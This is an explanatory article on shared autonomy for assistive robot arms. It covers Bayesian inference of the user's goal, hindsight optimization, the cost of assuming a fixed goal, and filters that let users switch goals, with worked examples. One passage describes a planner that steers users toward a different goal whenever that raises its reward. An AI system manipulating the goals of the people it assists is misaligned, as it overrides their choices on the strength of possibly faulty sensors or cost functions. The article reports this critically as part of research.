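# Shared autonomy when the robot's help changes what the user wants

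## How an assistive robot infers a goal and why it assumes the goal is fixed

In shared autonomy, a user's inputs and a robot's own planning together determine how the robot moves. Engineers have applied it to wheelchairs, surgical tools, remote manipulators, and the assistive arms that people with motor impairments use to pick up objects or feed themselves. These arms are tedious to steer by hand because the gripper can move and turn in six ways, while a joystick controls only two at a time. The user of a commercial arm like the Kinova Mico has to keep pressing a button to change which pair of motions the joystick controls. A robot that can work out what the user is trying to do can take over some of this work. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as neither fully automating the task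 nor leaving the person with the whole burden of control.

To help, the robot needs to know the user's goal, meaning the outcome the user is pursuing now. Most systems infer the goal from how the user moves the joystick instead of having the user announce it. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out that there is often a continuum of goals to choose from (where exactly to set something down, how big a bite to cut), and that earlier work found explicit commands a poor basis for collaboration.

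Suppose a user is steering a robot arm that holds an object, and wants to put the object in the left of two trays on the far side of a table. The robot's sensors detect that the left tray is full, but the user has not noticed. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) simulated a version of this task in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, with three trays, only one of which had enough room for the object.

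### From joystick inputs to a belief over goals

The standard method starts with a list of candidate goals, here the two trays, and a value function for each. The function Q_g(x, u) gives the value of taking action u in state x, assuming that the goal is g and every later action is the best available. When the arm is in the middle of the table, a push to the left has a high value for the left tray and a low value for the right one.

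Next comes a model of how a user with a given goal behaves. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, use a common one:

p(u | x, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(x, u))

The probability that the user chooses an input increases exponentially with how good the input is. The constant β measures how reliably the user chooses good inputs. When β = 0, the inputs are random and carry no information about the goal. As β approaches infinity, the user always chooses the best input.

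Bayes' rule turns this model around. After each input the robot multiplies its old probability for every goal by the likelihood of that input under that goal, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

b_new(g) ∝ p(u | x, g) · b_old(g)

The result is the belief b over goals. The robot then takes the action a that maximizes the value averaged over this belief, Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, a).

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let there be three possible inputs: left, forward and right. For the left tray they are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, and for the right tray 0, 0.8 and 1. Forward does well both times because both trays are on the far side of the table. With β = 1, a user who wants the left tray pushes left about 46% of the time, and a user who wants the right tray does so about 17% of the time. If the robot starts at even odds, and the values stay the same as the arm moves, then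 repeated pushes to the left have this effect:

| Pushes to the left | Belief in the left tray | Value of moving forward | Value of moving left | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | forward |
| 1 | 73% | 0.80 | 0.73 | forward |
| 2 | 88% | 0.80 | 0.88 | left |
| 3 | 95% | 0.80 | 0.95 | left |

A push forward would not change the robot's belief, since it is equally likely under either goal. The robot also helps before it has any idea which tray the user wants, because moving forward is useful for both. This was the main insight of Javdani and colleagues. Most earlier systems followed a predict-then-act scheme, in which the robot starts helping only once it is confident of a single goal.

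Javdani and colleagues update the robot's belief about the goal from the user's inputs alone. They warn against inferring the goal from the arm's path, because the robot is partly responsible for that path. A robot that did so would steer the arm towards the tray it thought likely, observe the arm heading there, and become more confident in its guess.

What remains is arbitration, the rule that combines the user's input with the robot's assistance into one action. A common rule is a weighted average:

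a = α · a_R + (1 − α) · a_H

Here a_H is the user's input and a_R is the robot's. The user has full control at α = 0 and the robot has full control at α = 1. Designers can fix α in advance (Tian and colleagues kept it at 0.5 in their simulations) or let it rise with the robot's confidence about the goal. Farhadi and colleagues list other schemes, such as handing control back and forth at set moments, or having the user position the gripper while the robot controls its orientation. In Javdani and colleagues' system, the robot first observes the user's input, then chooses a motion to add to it.

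The user can see how the robot's arm moves but not which goal the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes people who keep steering after the robot has correctly inferred their goal, because they can't tell that it has. It proposes having the arm move in a way that makes the robot's guess obvious.

### Planning with a hidden goal

These methods build on the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Solving an MDP means finding the action in every state that gives the highest expected total reward. If the robot knew that the user wanted the left tray, it could choose its motions by solving an MDP.

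In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the planner cannot observe the whole state, so it keeps a probability distribution over possible states and has to find the best action for each distribution. Even with two trays there are infinitely many distributions, one for every probability between 0 and 1. The value of an action also depends partly on the information it will provide later. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021) describes the exact solution as computationally intractable.

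An assistive robot can see the table, the arm and the joystick, but it doesn't know the user's goal. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, call this a hidden-goal MDP. The user's goal is drawn at random from a distribution at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the end. The user follows a policy for that goal, and the assistant observes the user's actions and takes turns acting with them. This is equivalent to a collection of ordinary MDPs, one per goal, that all have the same states. If the user might want either the left tray or the right tray, there is one MDP for each, and the robot has to infer which one it has been in since the start.

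Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016), in *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, showed that the same reduction works whenever the hidden variables are constant or change deterministically, and their algorithm handled models with up to 10^20 states. The reduction would therefore cover a goal that changes on a known schedule, but not one that the user might or might not reconsider.

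Some assistance problems are hard to solve even when the goal is fixed. Fern and Tadepalli proved that optimal assistance in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such problems. But the result comes from unusual cases in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

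The outlook is much better if the user is competent and can accept or ignore help. Fern and Tadepalli's example is a doorman who opens doors ahead of a person walking through a grid of rooms. The doorman does well by offering the help that suits the largest share of the goals still consistent with what the user has done. Fern and Tadepalli show that each rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability, so the assistant guesses wrong at most once with two equally likely goals and at most three times with eight. This limit depends on the goal staying fixed, because the assistant rules goals out permanently and the limit would no longer hold if the user returned to one of them.

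The same structure, in which a person knows the objective and a robot has a Bayesian belief about it, defines an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) works through an example in which the person and the robot build a shape out of blocks.

Javdani and colleagues needed a method that would run on a real arm, with continuous positions and velocities, where solving even the fixed-goal POMDP is infeasible. They explicitly assume that the goal is fixed. The full state is a pair (x, g), where g is the goal, and every transition changes x to x′ but leaves g unchanged. They also assume that the user acts without considering what the robot will do. The way of reaching the goal can still vary. In one illustration, the robot allows for 16 ways of grasping the same ball.

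Their approximation, hindsight optimization, consists in supposing that the robot will learn the goal for certain at the next time step. The expected cost from a belief b is then simply the average of the costs for each known goal:

V(b) = Σ_g b(g) · V_g(x)

Assuming that the uncertainty will soon vanish is too optimistic, and it means that the robot never acts just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues thought this acceptable and even an advantage, because the user's constant input supplies the information anyway and people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers. With a simple distance-based cost function, the robot could update its belief and its action 50 times a second.

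The fixed-goal assumption in that formula lets the robot calculate V_left and V_right separately, each as the solution of its own MDP, and use the belief only to weight them. If the goal could change, V_left would have to include the chance that the user will want the right tray three seconds from now, so the robot would have to solve the two problems together. That is still manageable if the robot knows the probability of a switch and cannot affect it. If the probability depends on what the robot does, planning becomes a harder kind of problem, because the robot also needs a model of how its own motion affects the user's goal.

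Assuming a fixed goal also simplifies the robot's belief. If the same goal g produces every input, the robot can update its belief by multiplying in the likelihood of each new input. A push from ten seconds ago then counts as much as the latest one, so a user who switches has to undo all the effort they put into the old goal, as Aronson and Short show.

A model can also allow the goal to change. *NOPA* (2023), which concerns home assistants, includes a separate transition function that gives the probability of the next goal given the current one, the state of the world and the helper's action. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recasts the standard method as a special case of a particle filter, a technique for tracking a hidden quantity that changes. A particle filter has an observation model, which reweights the current guesses as evidence comes in, and a transition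 model, which generates new guesses as the situation develops. Conventional shared autonomy uses the transition model once, to list the possible goals at the start, and afterwards only reweights them.

Fu and colleagues' system repeatedly updates its list of possible goals, using a large language model to propose them. Once the user has opened the oven, for example, "put food in the oven" may join the list. In a study with 12 participants, this reduced the time people spent steering. Fu and colleagues describe most existing approaches as relying on a static set of goals. A static set differs slightly from a fixed goal, since a user can waver between two trays that were both on the list from the start. But a system that never runs its transition model doesn't allow for wavering either.

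### What the fixed-goal method achieved

The experiments of Javdani and colleagues, now almost a decade old, gave good evidence for hindsight optimization over predict-then-act. In the first, ten people with robotics experience used joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joysticks less, but they felt more in control with predict-then-act and tended to prefer it, though not significantly. One of them disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own".

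In the second, harder task, participants had to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. Most of the work was turning the fork at the beginning, before a predict-then-act system can identify which bite the person wants. That system assisted only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence required to start. With hindsight optimization, the whole alignment took 18.5 seconds on average, and participants ranked it above predict-then-act. In a third experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around gift boxes while a robot stamped them. The robot never came within the collision distance under hindsight optimization, but it did for 0.44% of trial time under predict-then-act. However, the job took longer with hindsight optimization (65.9 seconds against 60.6).

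None of these studies tests the fixed-goal assumption much. People in the feeding study said aloud which bite they wanted before they began to steer, and those in the grasping study worked through a set of assigned objects, so the goal was constant by design. Users in the gift-wrapping task did move from box to box, and the robot replanned when they did, but it was choosing its own box and keeping out of their way, so they didn't have to compete with it for control of the same arm.

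### Why a goal changes, and how a system can get it wrong

In the tray example, the user has been pushing left and now starts to push right. They may have changed their mind for reasons unrelated to the task so far, such as wanting to keep the left tray for something else. They may have learned something, for instance by seeing that the left tray is full. Tian and colleagues mention a user who heads for one goal and changes their mind on realising that another is easier to reach. Or the robot's behaviour may have influenced them, if the arm kept drifting right and they eventually went along with it. Javdani and colleagues cite a 2017 model of this last case by Nikolaidis and colleagues, which gives each user an adaptability, the probability that the user switches to the goal the robot appears to pursue when it differs from their own. Javdani and colleagues judged this model more general than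 their own but intractable for continuous states and actions.

These reasons can overlap. A robot that pulls to the right may wear the user down, or its pull may prompt the user to look at the left tray and learn the reason for it. The goal may not have changed at all. Tian and colleagues note that one could describe their simulated users as having a constant reward and changing only their subgoals. On that description, the tray user wanted a tray with room in it all along. They add that a robot will often not represent this hierarchy, and for such a robot the goal has changed. It is also possible that only the user's inputs have changed. Aronson and Short, citing their earlier work, describe users who explore how an assistive system behaves and alter their inputs to get it where they want. A push to the right can therefore be a way of correcting the robot's help on the way to the left tray.

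The belief update treats all of these cases alike, raising the probability of the right tray without recording why. But a user who has seen that one tray is full wants help reaching the other, while a user who has given in to a robot with a faulty sensor would be better served if the robot assisted less.

A robot can make the mistake of ignoring a change of goal. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes an experiment in which monkeys steered a robot through a brain implant, and the target jumped to a new location when the robot had covered about 40 to 60% of the distance. In some runs the animal and the system both adapted quickly, but success also dropped. The paper's explanation is that when a monkey changed course late, the system had often already assigned high confidence to the old target, and its corrections could override the animal's steering. Newer designs try to avoid this. *Intent-Informed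 Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a controller that gradually adjusts the robot's share of control from the start of the task, so that it can respond when the user's intent changes. However, the test task was to take three items out of a tote in a specific order, so the changes of goal were planned in advance.

The opposite error is to exploit the user's readiness to change. A robot that assumes a fixed goal may push a user off course by accident, when its belief is wrong and its assistance strong, but it has no incentive to change the user's goal because its model treats that as impossible. If the model lets the robot's actions change the goal, the robot can lower its cost by changing it. Tian and colleagues built a planner of this type. Its objective in the tray task doesn't include influencing the user, but the planner does so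 whenever that leads to a higher reward. They also assume that the robot knows which goal leads to success. This is reasonable when the left tray is full, and a user who ends up at the right tray is better off. But the same calculation could favour redirecting the user if the sensor were faulty, or if the designer had written a cost function that favoured the right tray only because it was easier for the arm to reach.

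## Working out what the fixed-goal assumption costs

A user who changes their mind halfway through a task has to steer against the robot's help until the robot's estimate of their goal shifts away from the old one. Aronson and Short worked out how much steering this takes in the algorithm of Javdani and colleagues. They used control theory, which studies how to choose inputs that drive a changing system to a desired output.

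Aronson and Short treat the user as the controller and the robot together with its assistance as the machine, whereas control engineers normally start with a machine and design a controller for it. This lets them study the system without assuming anything about how the user behaves. That is useful because users may change how they steer in response to the robot's help, as the two had argued earlier in 2024 in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*. The analysis also covers a user who switches goals, which Javdani and colleagues had ruled out by assumption.

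### The belief is a running total

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log b_new(g) = log b_old(g) + log p(u | x, g) − log Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every goal, so it cancels when we compare two of them. With two trays, it is enough to follow the log-odds, Λ = log(b(left) / b(right)), which are zero when the trays are equally likely and positive when the left tray is ahead:

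Λ_new = Λ_old + log( p(u | x, left) / p(u | x, right) )

Each input adds or subtracts evidence, and Λ is the sum. Control engineers call this a pure integrator. Λ has no upper limit, so it keeps growing for as long as the user pushes left.

Suppose that the user makes n pushes to the left, each adding an amount c₁, and then switches to the right tray, with each push to the right subtracting c₂. If the robot started at even odds, it returns to even odds after m pushes to the right, where

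m = n · c₁ / c₂

The effort needed to redirect the robot is therefore proportional to the effort already spent on the first goal, and equal to it when pushes in the two directions are equally informative.

Suppose each push is three times as likely under the goal it points to as under the other goal. A push to the left then adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the log-odds of the left tray. Ten of these pushes bring the log-odds to about 10.99, a probability of 99.998%. The user then needs ten pushes to the right to bring the probability back to 50%, and an eleventh to make the right tray more likely.

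After five pushes to the left, the robot's belief is already 99.6%. The next five raise it by less than half a percentage point but double the number of pushes needed to undo it. A designer who watched only the probabilities would see almost no difference between a robot that the user can redirect in five pushes and one that takes ten, or a hundred.

In a system that updates its belief 50 times a second, as Javdani and colleagues' did, someone who has steered left for four seconds has to steer right for about four seconds just to bring the left and right goals back to equal probability. This would take less time if the later inputs were less ambiguous than the earlier ones.

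How much those four seconds matter depends on the arbitration. Suppose the user pushes right at full strength while the robot, whose confidence in the left tray is still high, pulls left at full strength. If the robot's share of control α is 0.1, the arm moves right at 80% of full speed, and the user may hardly notice. At α = 0.5 the arm stands still. At α = 0.7 it moves left, against the user, at 40% of full speed. These settings are realistic. Fu and colleagues used a share of 0.1 once their robot's confidence in a goal exceeded 80%, and Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, let the share rise to 0.7.

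Designers still use the plain running total. *Legible Shared Autonomy* updates its belief this way over a fixed set of goals, and so does *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), which scores each input with a mixture of two similarity measures. One compares directions and is very sensitive to input noise, while the other is smoother but responds slowly when the goal changes. Adjusting the mixture changes how much evidence each input adds, but the evidence still accumulates without limit.

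### Letting old evidence fade

Aronson and Short propose a small correction, which is to multiply the old total by a number k between 0 and 1 before adding the new evidence:

Λ_new = k · Λ_old + log( p(u | x, left) / p(u | x, right) )

With k = 1 this is the original update, and with k = 0 the robot uses only the latest input. For values in between, the weight of each input shrinks by a factor of k at every step, so at k = 0.8 a push from ten steps ago keeps about 11% of its original weight.

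Ten pushes to the left now give log-odds of about 4.90 instead of 10.99. If the user then switches, the first push to the right lowers the log-odds to 2.82, the second to 1.16 and the third to −0.17, so three pushes reverse the belief. The table below follows the switch under both rules. It also shows which way the robot would steer if the motions had the same values as in the earlier tray example, where moving left is best when the left tray is more than 80% likely, moving right when it is less than 20% likely, and moving forward in between.

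| Pushes to the right after ten to the left | Belief in the left tray, k = 1 | Robot steers | Belief in the left tray, k = 0.8 | Robot steers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.998% | left | 99.3% | left |
| 1 | 99.995% | left | 94% | left |
| 2 | 99.98% | left | 76% | forward |
| 3 | 99.95% | left | 46% | forward |
| 5 | 99.6% | left | 11% | right |
| 9 | 75% | forward | 2% | right |
| 10 | 50% | forward | 1% | right |
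| 12 | 10% | right | 1% | right |

After the user switches, the robot pulls towards the old tray for eight pushes without the correction and for one push with k = 0.8.

With this correction, a robot that discounts old evidence also discounts evidence that is still good. Under constant input, the log-odds approach a ceiling of c / (1 − k), where c is the evidence from one push. For k = 0.8, the ceiling is five pushes' worth, or about 5.49, so the robot's confidence never rises above about 99.6%. That alone is harmless, because a sensible robot would act the same at 99.6% as at 99.998%.

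Pauses are more of a problem. In Javdani and colleagues' system the goal probabilities stay the same while the user gives no input. With k = 0.8, a belief that has reached the ceiling falls to about 64% after ten steps without input. Other values of k give the following results:

| k | Highest belief under constant input | Opposing pushes that reverse the belief after ten pushes | Belief after a ten-step pause, starting from the highest |
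| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no ceiling | 11 | unchanged |
| 0.9 | 99.998% | 5 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 99.6% | 3 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 2 | 50% |

The same parameter, k, sets how quickly the robot's belief reverses and how quickly it fades. If the log-odds start at their ceiling, C, they fall to k^m · C after m steps without input and to C · (2k^m − 1) after m opposing pushes. When k^m = 1/2, the first expression equals C/2 and the second equals zero. The number of opposing pushes that bring a fully confident robot back to even odds is therefore also the half-life of its belief during a pause, which is about 3.1 steps for k = 0.8. No choice of k lets the belief reverse in three pushes and also last through a minute-long pause. A designer could avoid this by applying k only on steps when the user gives an input, so that the belief stays constant during a pause.

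Gopinath and Argall treat it as a benefit that the robot's belief about the user's goal fades during a pause. In their system, which came four years before Aronson and Short's analysis, the belief drifts back to equal probabilities whenever the user stops steering. They argue that input from people with motor impairments is full of gaps, and that a robot should ignore outdated information when it has nothing new to go on. But one reason they give for the gaps is that users have to stop to change control modes. Someone who stops to press the mode button usually still wants the same object afterwards. If the belief faded during every press, the robot would lose track of the goal repeatedly in a single reach.

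The user's mistakes also mislead the robot more easily when its belief fades. Suppose the joystick allows only left and right, and a user who wants the left tray pushes the wrong way a quarter of the time, perhaps because of a tremor. Each input is then exactly as informative as in the example. With k = 1, the errors average out, and after 50 inputs the robot will almost never favour the wrong tray. With k = 0.8, only the last few inputs carry much weight, so the robot favours the wrong tray on roughly one step in twenty, however long the user continues. A lower k therefore suits users who steer more precisely and change their goals more often.

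The right value of k also depends on how often the robot updates its belief. At 50 updates a second, k = 0.8 gives a half-life of about 0.06 seconds, far too short to be useful. A half-life of one second would require a k of about 0.986.

Research on human perception gives some guidance on when to use fading. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the best way to judge which of two sources is producing a noisy signal when the source may switch at any step with probability H. A pure running total is optimal only if H = 0. When the observer is still unsure, the optimal rule is close to multiplying the old log-odds by 1 − 2H. By this approximation, k = 0.8 suits a user who switches on about one input in ten.

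When the observer is already confident, the optimal rule limits the old belief it carries over to at most log((1 − H) / H). For H = 0.1 that is about 2.20, or a probability of 90%, whereas the k = 0.8 rule can carry over as much as 4.39. Glaze and colleagues found that fading approximates the optimal rule better when each observation is weak, and that a running total with a fixed limit does better when each is strong.

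Fu and colleagues use such a limit, capping the probability of any goal at 95%. In the two-tray example, three opposing pushes would reverse a belief at that limit, the same number as with k = 0.8 after ten pushes. But the limit does not make the robot forget anything during a pause. Other designs mix a small uniform probability into the belief at every step, as in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (2021), or discard past actions that don't fit the new goal once they detect a change, as in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025).

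Aronson and Short also suggest adding a term that depends on the difference between the current input and the previous one. This would make the robot respond the moment the user reverses direction. But if the rest of the update remained a running total, a term proportional to that difference would give only a one-off boost, and the accumulated evidence for the old goal would remain.

Aronson and Short proposed both changes for future user studies to evaluate, but did not test either with users themselves, and no such study of k seems to have appeared since. The existing evidence is indirect. Gopinath and Argall simulated 500 trials in which a point moved through space towards one of three to five goals, with the goal changing at random every five to eight time steps. Their fading belief identified the current goal 87.46% of the time, compared with 59.15% for a memory-based method. A Bayesian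 update that included a probability of switching goals did about as well, at 87.43%, so the advantage wasn't specific to their way of forgetting.

This simulation favoured forgetful methods, since few people change their minds every five to eight time steps in trials that average 615 steps. It also did not score the periods without input, when fading does the most damage. Gopinath and Argall's pilot study with eight people doesn't show whether fading helps, because it compared ways of switching control modes and used the same fading belief throughout. Fu and colleagues compared their whole system with others and did not test the 95% limit separately. The algebra shows convincingly that a pure running total is slow to register a late change of goal, but how much a given k would help real users is still unknown.

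### Motions that the assistance can't produce

Aronson and Short also asked which motions a user can produce at all with the assistance. Some motions are impossible whatever the robot believes about the user's goal, so the user can't produce them however long they spend changing that belief.

The robot chooses the action a that maximizes the average value Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, a). The user's inputs affect only the weights b(g), which are always positive, so the robot never chooses an action if another is better for every goal on the list. Every action it can choose is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one goal without being worse for another.

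In the tray example, moving forward is worth 0.8 for either tray. Suppose the user wants to raise the arm first, to clear a glass that the robot hasn't detected, and the robot calculates that raising the arm is worth 0.4 for either tray. Moving forward then scores higher whichever tray the user wants, so no sequence of joystick inputs will make the assistance raise the arm.

The robot may never choose some actions even though they are Pareto-optimal. If moving forward were worth only 0.45 for either tray, it would still be Pareto-optimal, because moving left is worthless for the right tray and moving right is worthless for the left one. But moving toward the more likely tray would have an expected value of at least 0.5, so the robot would never move forward.

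This limit holds for any value functions and any finite list of goals, but it assumes pure assistance, in which the arm carries out only the robot's chosen action. Javdani and colleagues' system adds the assistance to the user's own motion, so a user could still raise the arm while the robot pushes it forward.

For a second result, Aronson and Short simplify the setting. The robot moves through empty space at constant speed, and the value of a motion is how well it lines up with the direction to the goal: Q_g(x, a) = (g − x) · a, where g and x are now positions. The belief-weighted average of these values is

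Σ_g b(g) (g − x) · a = (x* − x) · a, where x* = Σ_g b(g) g

The robot therefore heads straight for x*, the average position of the goals weighted by their probabilities, and stops there. If the trays are 30 cm to the left and right of centre and the robot assigns a 75% probability to the left one, it stops 15 cm left of centre.

The point x* always lies in the convex hull of the goals, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For two trays this is the line segment between them, and for three goals that are not in a line it is a triangle. When the arm is outside this region, the assistance pulls it in, and the user can influence only the direction of approach. Inside the region, the user can bring the arm to any point, but only by giving inputs that shift the belief and so move x*. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise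 control. They suggest that this indirect control may explain why people are dissatisfied with shared autonomy even when it makes them faster, though they did not test this.

The fading correction has a side effect in this setting. When the belief fades during a pause, x* slides back towards the middle. With k = 0.8 and a fully confident robot, x* starts almost at the left tray and is less than 9 cm left of centre after ten steps without input. A user who lets go of the joystick near the left tray would see the arm start to drift away from the tray. With the original update, x* would stay where it was.

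Unlike the running total and the Pareto limit, the convex hull result depends on the simplified setting. The robot may have to leave the region to get around an obstacle between the arm and a tray. The value function is also consistent only when the arm is more than one step from the goal. Javdani and colleagues used a different cost function, which reduces the assistance as the arm approaches its target so that the user can make the final adjustments. Their system also adds the user's motion to the robot's, so a user who pushed hard enough could move the arm out of the region, although the assistance would keep pulling it back.

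Both limits do the most harm when what the user wants is not on the robot's list. Someone who decides to put the object on the near edge of the table, away from both trays, has a goal outside the convex hull, and the robot will interpret every input as a choice between the trays. A lower k wouldn't help, because it only makes the robot switch faster between the goals it already has. Fu and colleagues return full control to the user when the inputs point away from the assistance for every goal on the list. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) tested a related approach in a simulator, with tasks that included a goal the robot did not know. Participants then gave five demonstrations, and the robot used them to learn a cost function for the new goal.

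## Detecting a change of goal and letting the user redirect the robot

A decay factor weakens old evidence at the same rate whether or not the user has changed goals. A robot could instead estimate how likely a change is, and discard its old belief only when the user's inputs suggest one. To do that, it has to interpret surprising inputs. If a user who has been steering towards the left tray for several seconds suddenly pushes the joystick to the right, their hand may have slipped, or they may want the other tray.

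### Noise or a new goal

The robot has to judge whether a user's push is deliberate or a slip, a problem *Robot Trajectron V2* calls the action-noise dilemma. If the robot filters out the push as noise, it may carry the user to the wrong tray. If it follows every push, it reproduces every slip and gives no help. Some designers set a disagreement threshold, which returns control to the user when their command differs from the robot's by more than a fixed amount. But a large difference doesn't prove that the user's command was deliberate, and designers have no theory for choosing the threshold.

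*Robot Trajectron V2* instead weighs two kinds of uncertainty against each other. A neural network trained on recorded trajectories estimates what the user is likely to want, given the path so far and the surroundings, and a second model describes how noisy the interface is. A command that conflicts with the path so far is therefore stronger evidence of a change of goal when the interface is more reliable. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the path so far gives the left tray a 90% chance of being the goal, and then a command to the right arrives. If the interface garbles one command in twenty, the right tray's chance rises from 10% to 68%, making it the better guess. If the interface garbles three in ten, as a poor neural implant might, the right tray's chance rises to only 21%.

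### A filter that expects the user to switch

Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (2018), built the possibility of a switch into the belief update. Before using each new input, their robot allows for the chance that the user has changed goals since the last one:

b_new(g) ∝ p(u | x, g) · Σ_g′ P(g | g′) · b_old(g′)

Suppose the user switches goals with probability H at each step. With n goals, the probability P(g | g′) that a user who had goal g′ at the previous step has goal g now is 1 − H if the goal is the same and H / (n − 1) for each of the others. If H = 0, the update is the same as for a fixed goal. If H = (n − 1) / n, the user picks a goal at random at every step, so the user's past actions don't help the robot infer the current goal.

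In the two-tray example, where each push is three times as likely under the goal it points to, if H is 5%, steady pushes to the left bring the belief in the left tray to near 97.4%. Before each new input, the allowance for a switch lowers it to 92.7% (95% of 97.4%, plus 5% of 2.6%), and the next push to the left brings it back up. If the user starts pushing right, three pushes make the right tray the more likely goal, however long the user had been pushing left.

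Jain and Argall also tied the robot's share of control to its confidence, which they defined as the gap between the two most probable goals. The robot gives no assistance when the gap is below 30%, and its share reaches a maximum of 70% when the gap is above 90%. If the share rises in a straight line between those points, the switch goes like this:

| Pushes to the right | Belief in the left tray | Gap between the trays | Robot's share of control |
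| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 97% | 95% | 70%, towards the left |
| 1 | 81% | 62% | 37%, towards the left |
| 2 | 54% | 8% | none |
| 3 | 28% | 45% | 17%, towards the right |
| 4 | 12% | 75% | 53%, towards the right |

When the user changes goals, the robot stops helping with the old goal before it starts helping with the new one, so the user steers without assistance for one push. If the user had only pushed the wrong way once by mistake, the assistance would drop by about half for a moment and the arm would stay on course.

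A lower H makes the robot more confident in its current belief but slower to respond when the user changes goals. With H = 1%, the belief settles at 99.5% and takes four pushes to reverse, while with H = 10% it settles at 94.8% and takes two. Jain and Argall used 10% and left the effect of other values to future work. As with the decay factor, the right value depends on how often the robot updates. At 50 updates a second, H should be about 0.07% for a user who changes their mind every thirty seconds. Pauses also cause the same problem as before if the robot keeps allowing for switches while the user gives no input. With H = 5%, ten steps without input lower the belief from 97% to 67%.

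Jain and Argall tested the filter with 12 able-bodied novices steering a Kinova Mico arm with a joystick. In each of four tasks, the participants completed every goal and then did one more trial in which they changed goals partway and pressed a button to mark the change. They steered without assistance while four inference methods ran in the background. An "amnesic" method used only the arm's distance to each goal, and a memory-based method scored the whole path so far. The other two were versions of the filter, one using only distance and the other also using the joystick inputs.

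After a change of goal, the memory-based method often assigned a high probability to the wrong goal. The fuller filter did significantly better on log-loss, an error score that is high for confident mistakes (4.6 if the true goal was given a 1% chance, 0.9 if it was given 40%). A simpler measure is the share of time that a method assigned a high probability to the true goal. On this measure, the fuller filter did better in trials with a switch and the memory-based method did better in trials without one, but neither difference was significant.

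The participants also watched the arm replay 30 recorded trajectories, eight of which changed goal midway, and named the goal they thought the arm was heading for. They were right less often when the goal changed. The fuller filter was right more often than the participants, perhaps because they preferred saying "not sure" to risking a wrong answer.

When participants repeated the steering trials with the filter's help, they finished faster and changed control modes less often, and they were faster with the fuller version than with the distance-only one. But they did the unassisted trials first, then the distance-only version, then the fuller one, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The memory-based method never controlled the arm. No condition set H to zero while keeping the rest of the filter the same, so the study doesn't show how much the switching term contributed.

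Two other features of the filter make it harder for a user to switch goals. The filter counts closeness to a goal as evidence for that goal, which sets up the feedback loop that Javdani and colleagues warned about. It also passes the observations through a two-second moving average, which smooths out slips and small corrections. When the user reverses direction at full strength, that average takes about a second just to reach neutral.

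### When two goals share some of the same steps

A filter like this gives inputs less weight as they age, but age is a poor guide to what still matters in a task with many steps. Suppose someone chops vegetables and makes dressing for a salad, then decides to cook a stew instead. The chopping is already part of the work for the stew, so a robot that no longer accounts for it will misjudge what is left to do. A robot that gives every step full weight will try to find one dish that explains both the chopping and the dressing.

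*I've Changed My Mind*, by Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, addresses changes of goal in a kitchen where a user and a robot take turns. Each chooses from a list of actions, such as fetching an ingredient or switching on an appliance, and neither can repeat an action. The robot has a list of every possible goal and a policy bank, a large but incomplete collection of action sequences that would achieve those goals.

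The robot keeps up to three candidate sequences. Each is a subset of the user's past actions that could all belong to one goal, and is a guess about which past actions are relevant to the current goal. When the user does something new, the robot adds it to every candidate and checks the results against the policy bank. The robot carries on if at least one candidate still fits a known way of reaching some goal, and otherwise concludes that the user has changed goals.

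Suppose the user fetches yoghurt, switches on a blender, and then spoons the yoghurt into a glass. In this made-up kitchen, no recipe includes both using the blender and spooning yoghurt into a glass, so the robot infers that the user has changed goals. To decide which earlier actions to keep, it ranks them by generality, meaning how commonly they occur across the different goals, and drops the least general first. Here that is switching on the blender, which only a smoothie requires. Fetching yoghurt and spooning it into a glass are both steps in making a parfait, so they become a new candidate sequence.

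The robot also chooses its own actions so that the user's next one will be informative. Ghose and colleagues call a user's action a differentiating action if it helps with only a few of the goals that are still possible. To find these actions, the robot gives each one a point for every such goal it serves. With three recipes, the scores might be:

| Action | Smoothie | Parfait | Porridge | Total |
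| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch fruit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fetch yoghurt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Switch on the blender | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spoon yoghurt into a glass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boil water | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

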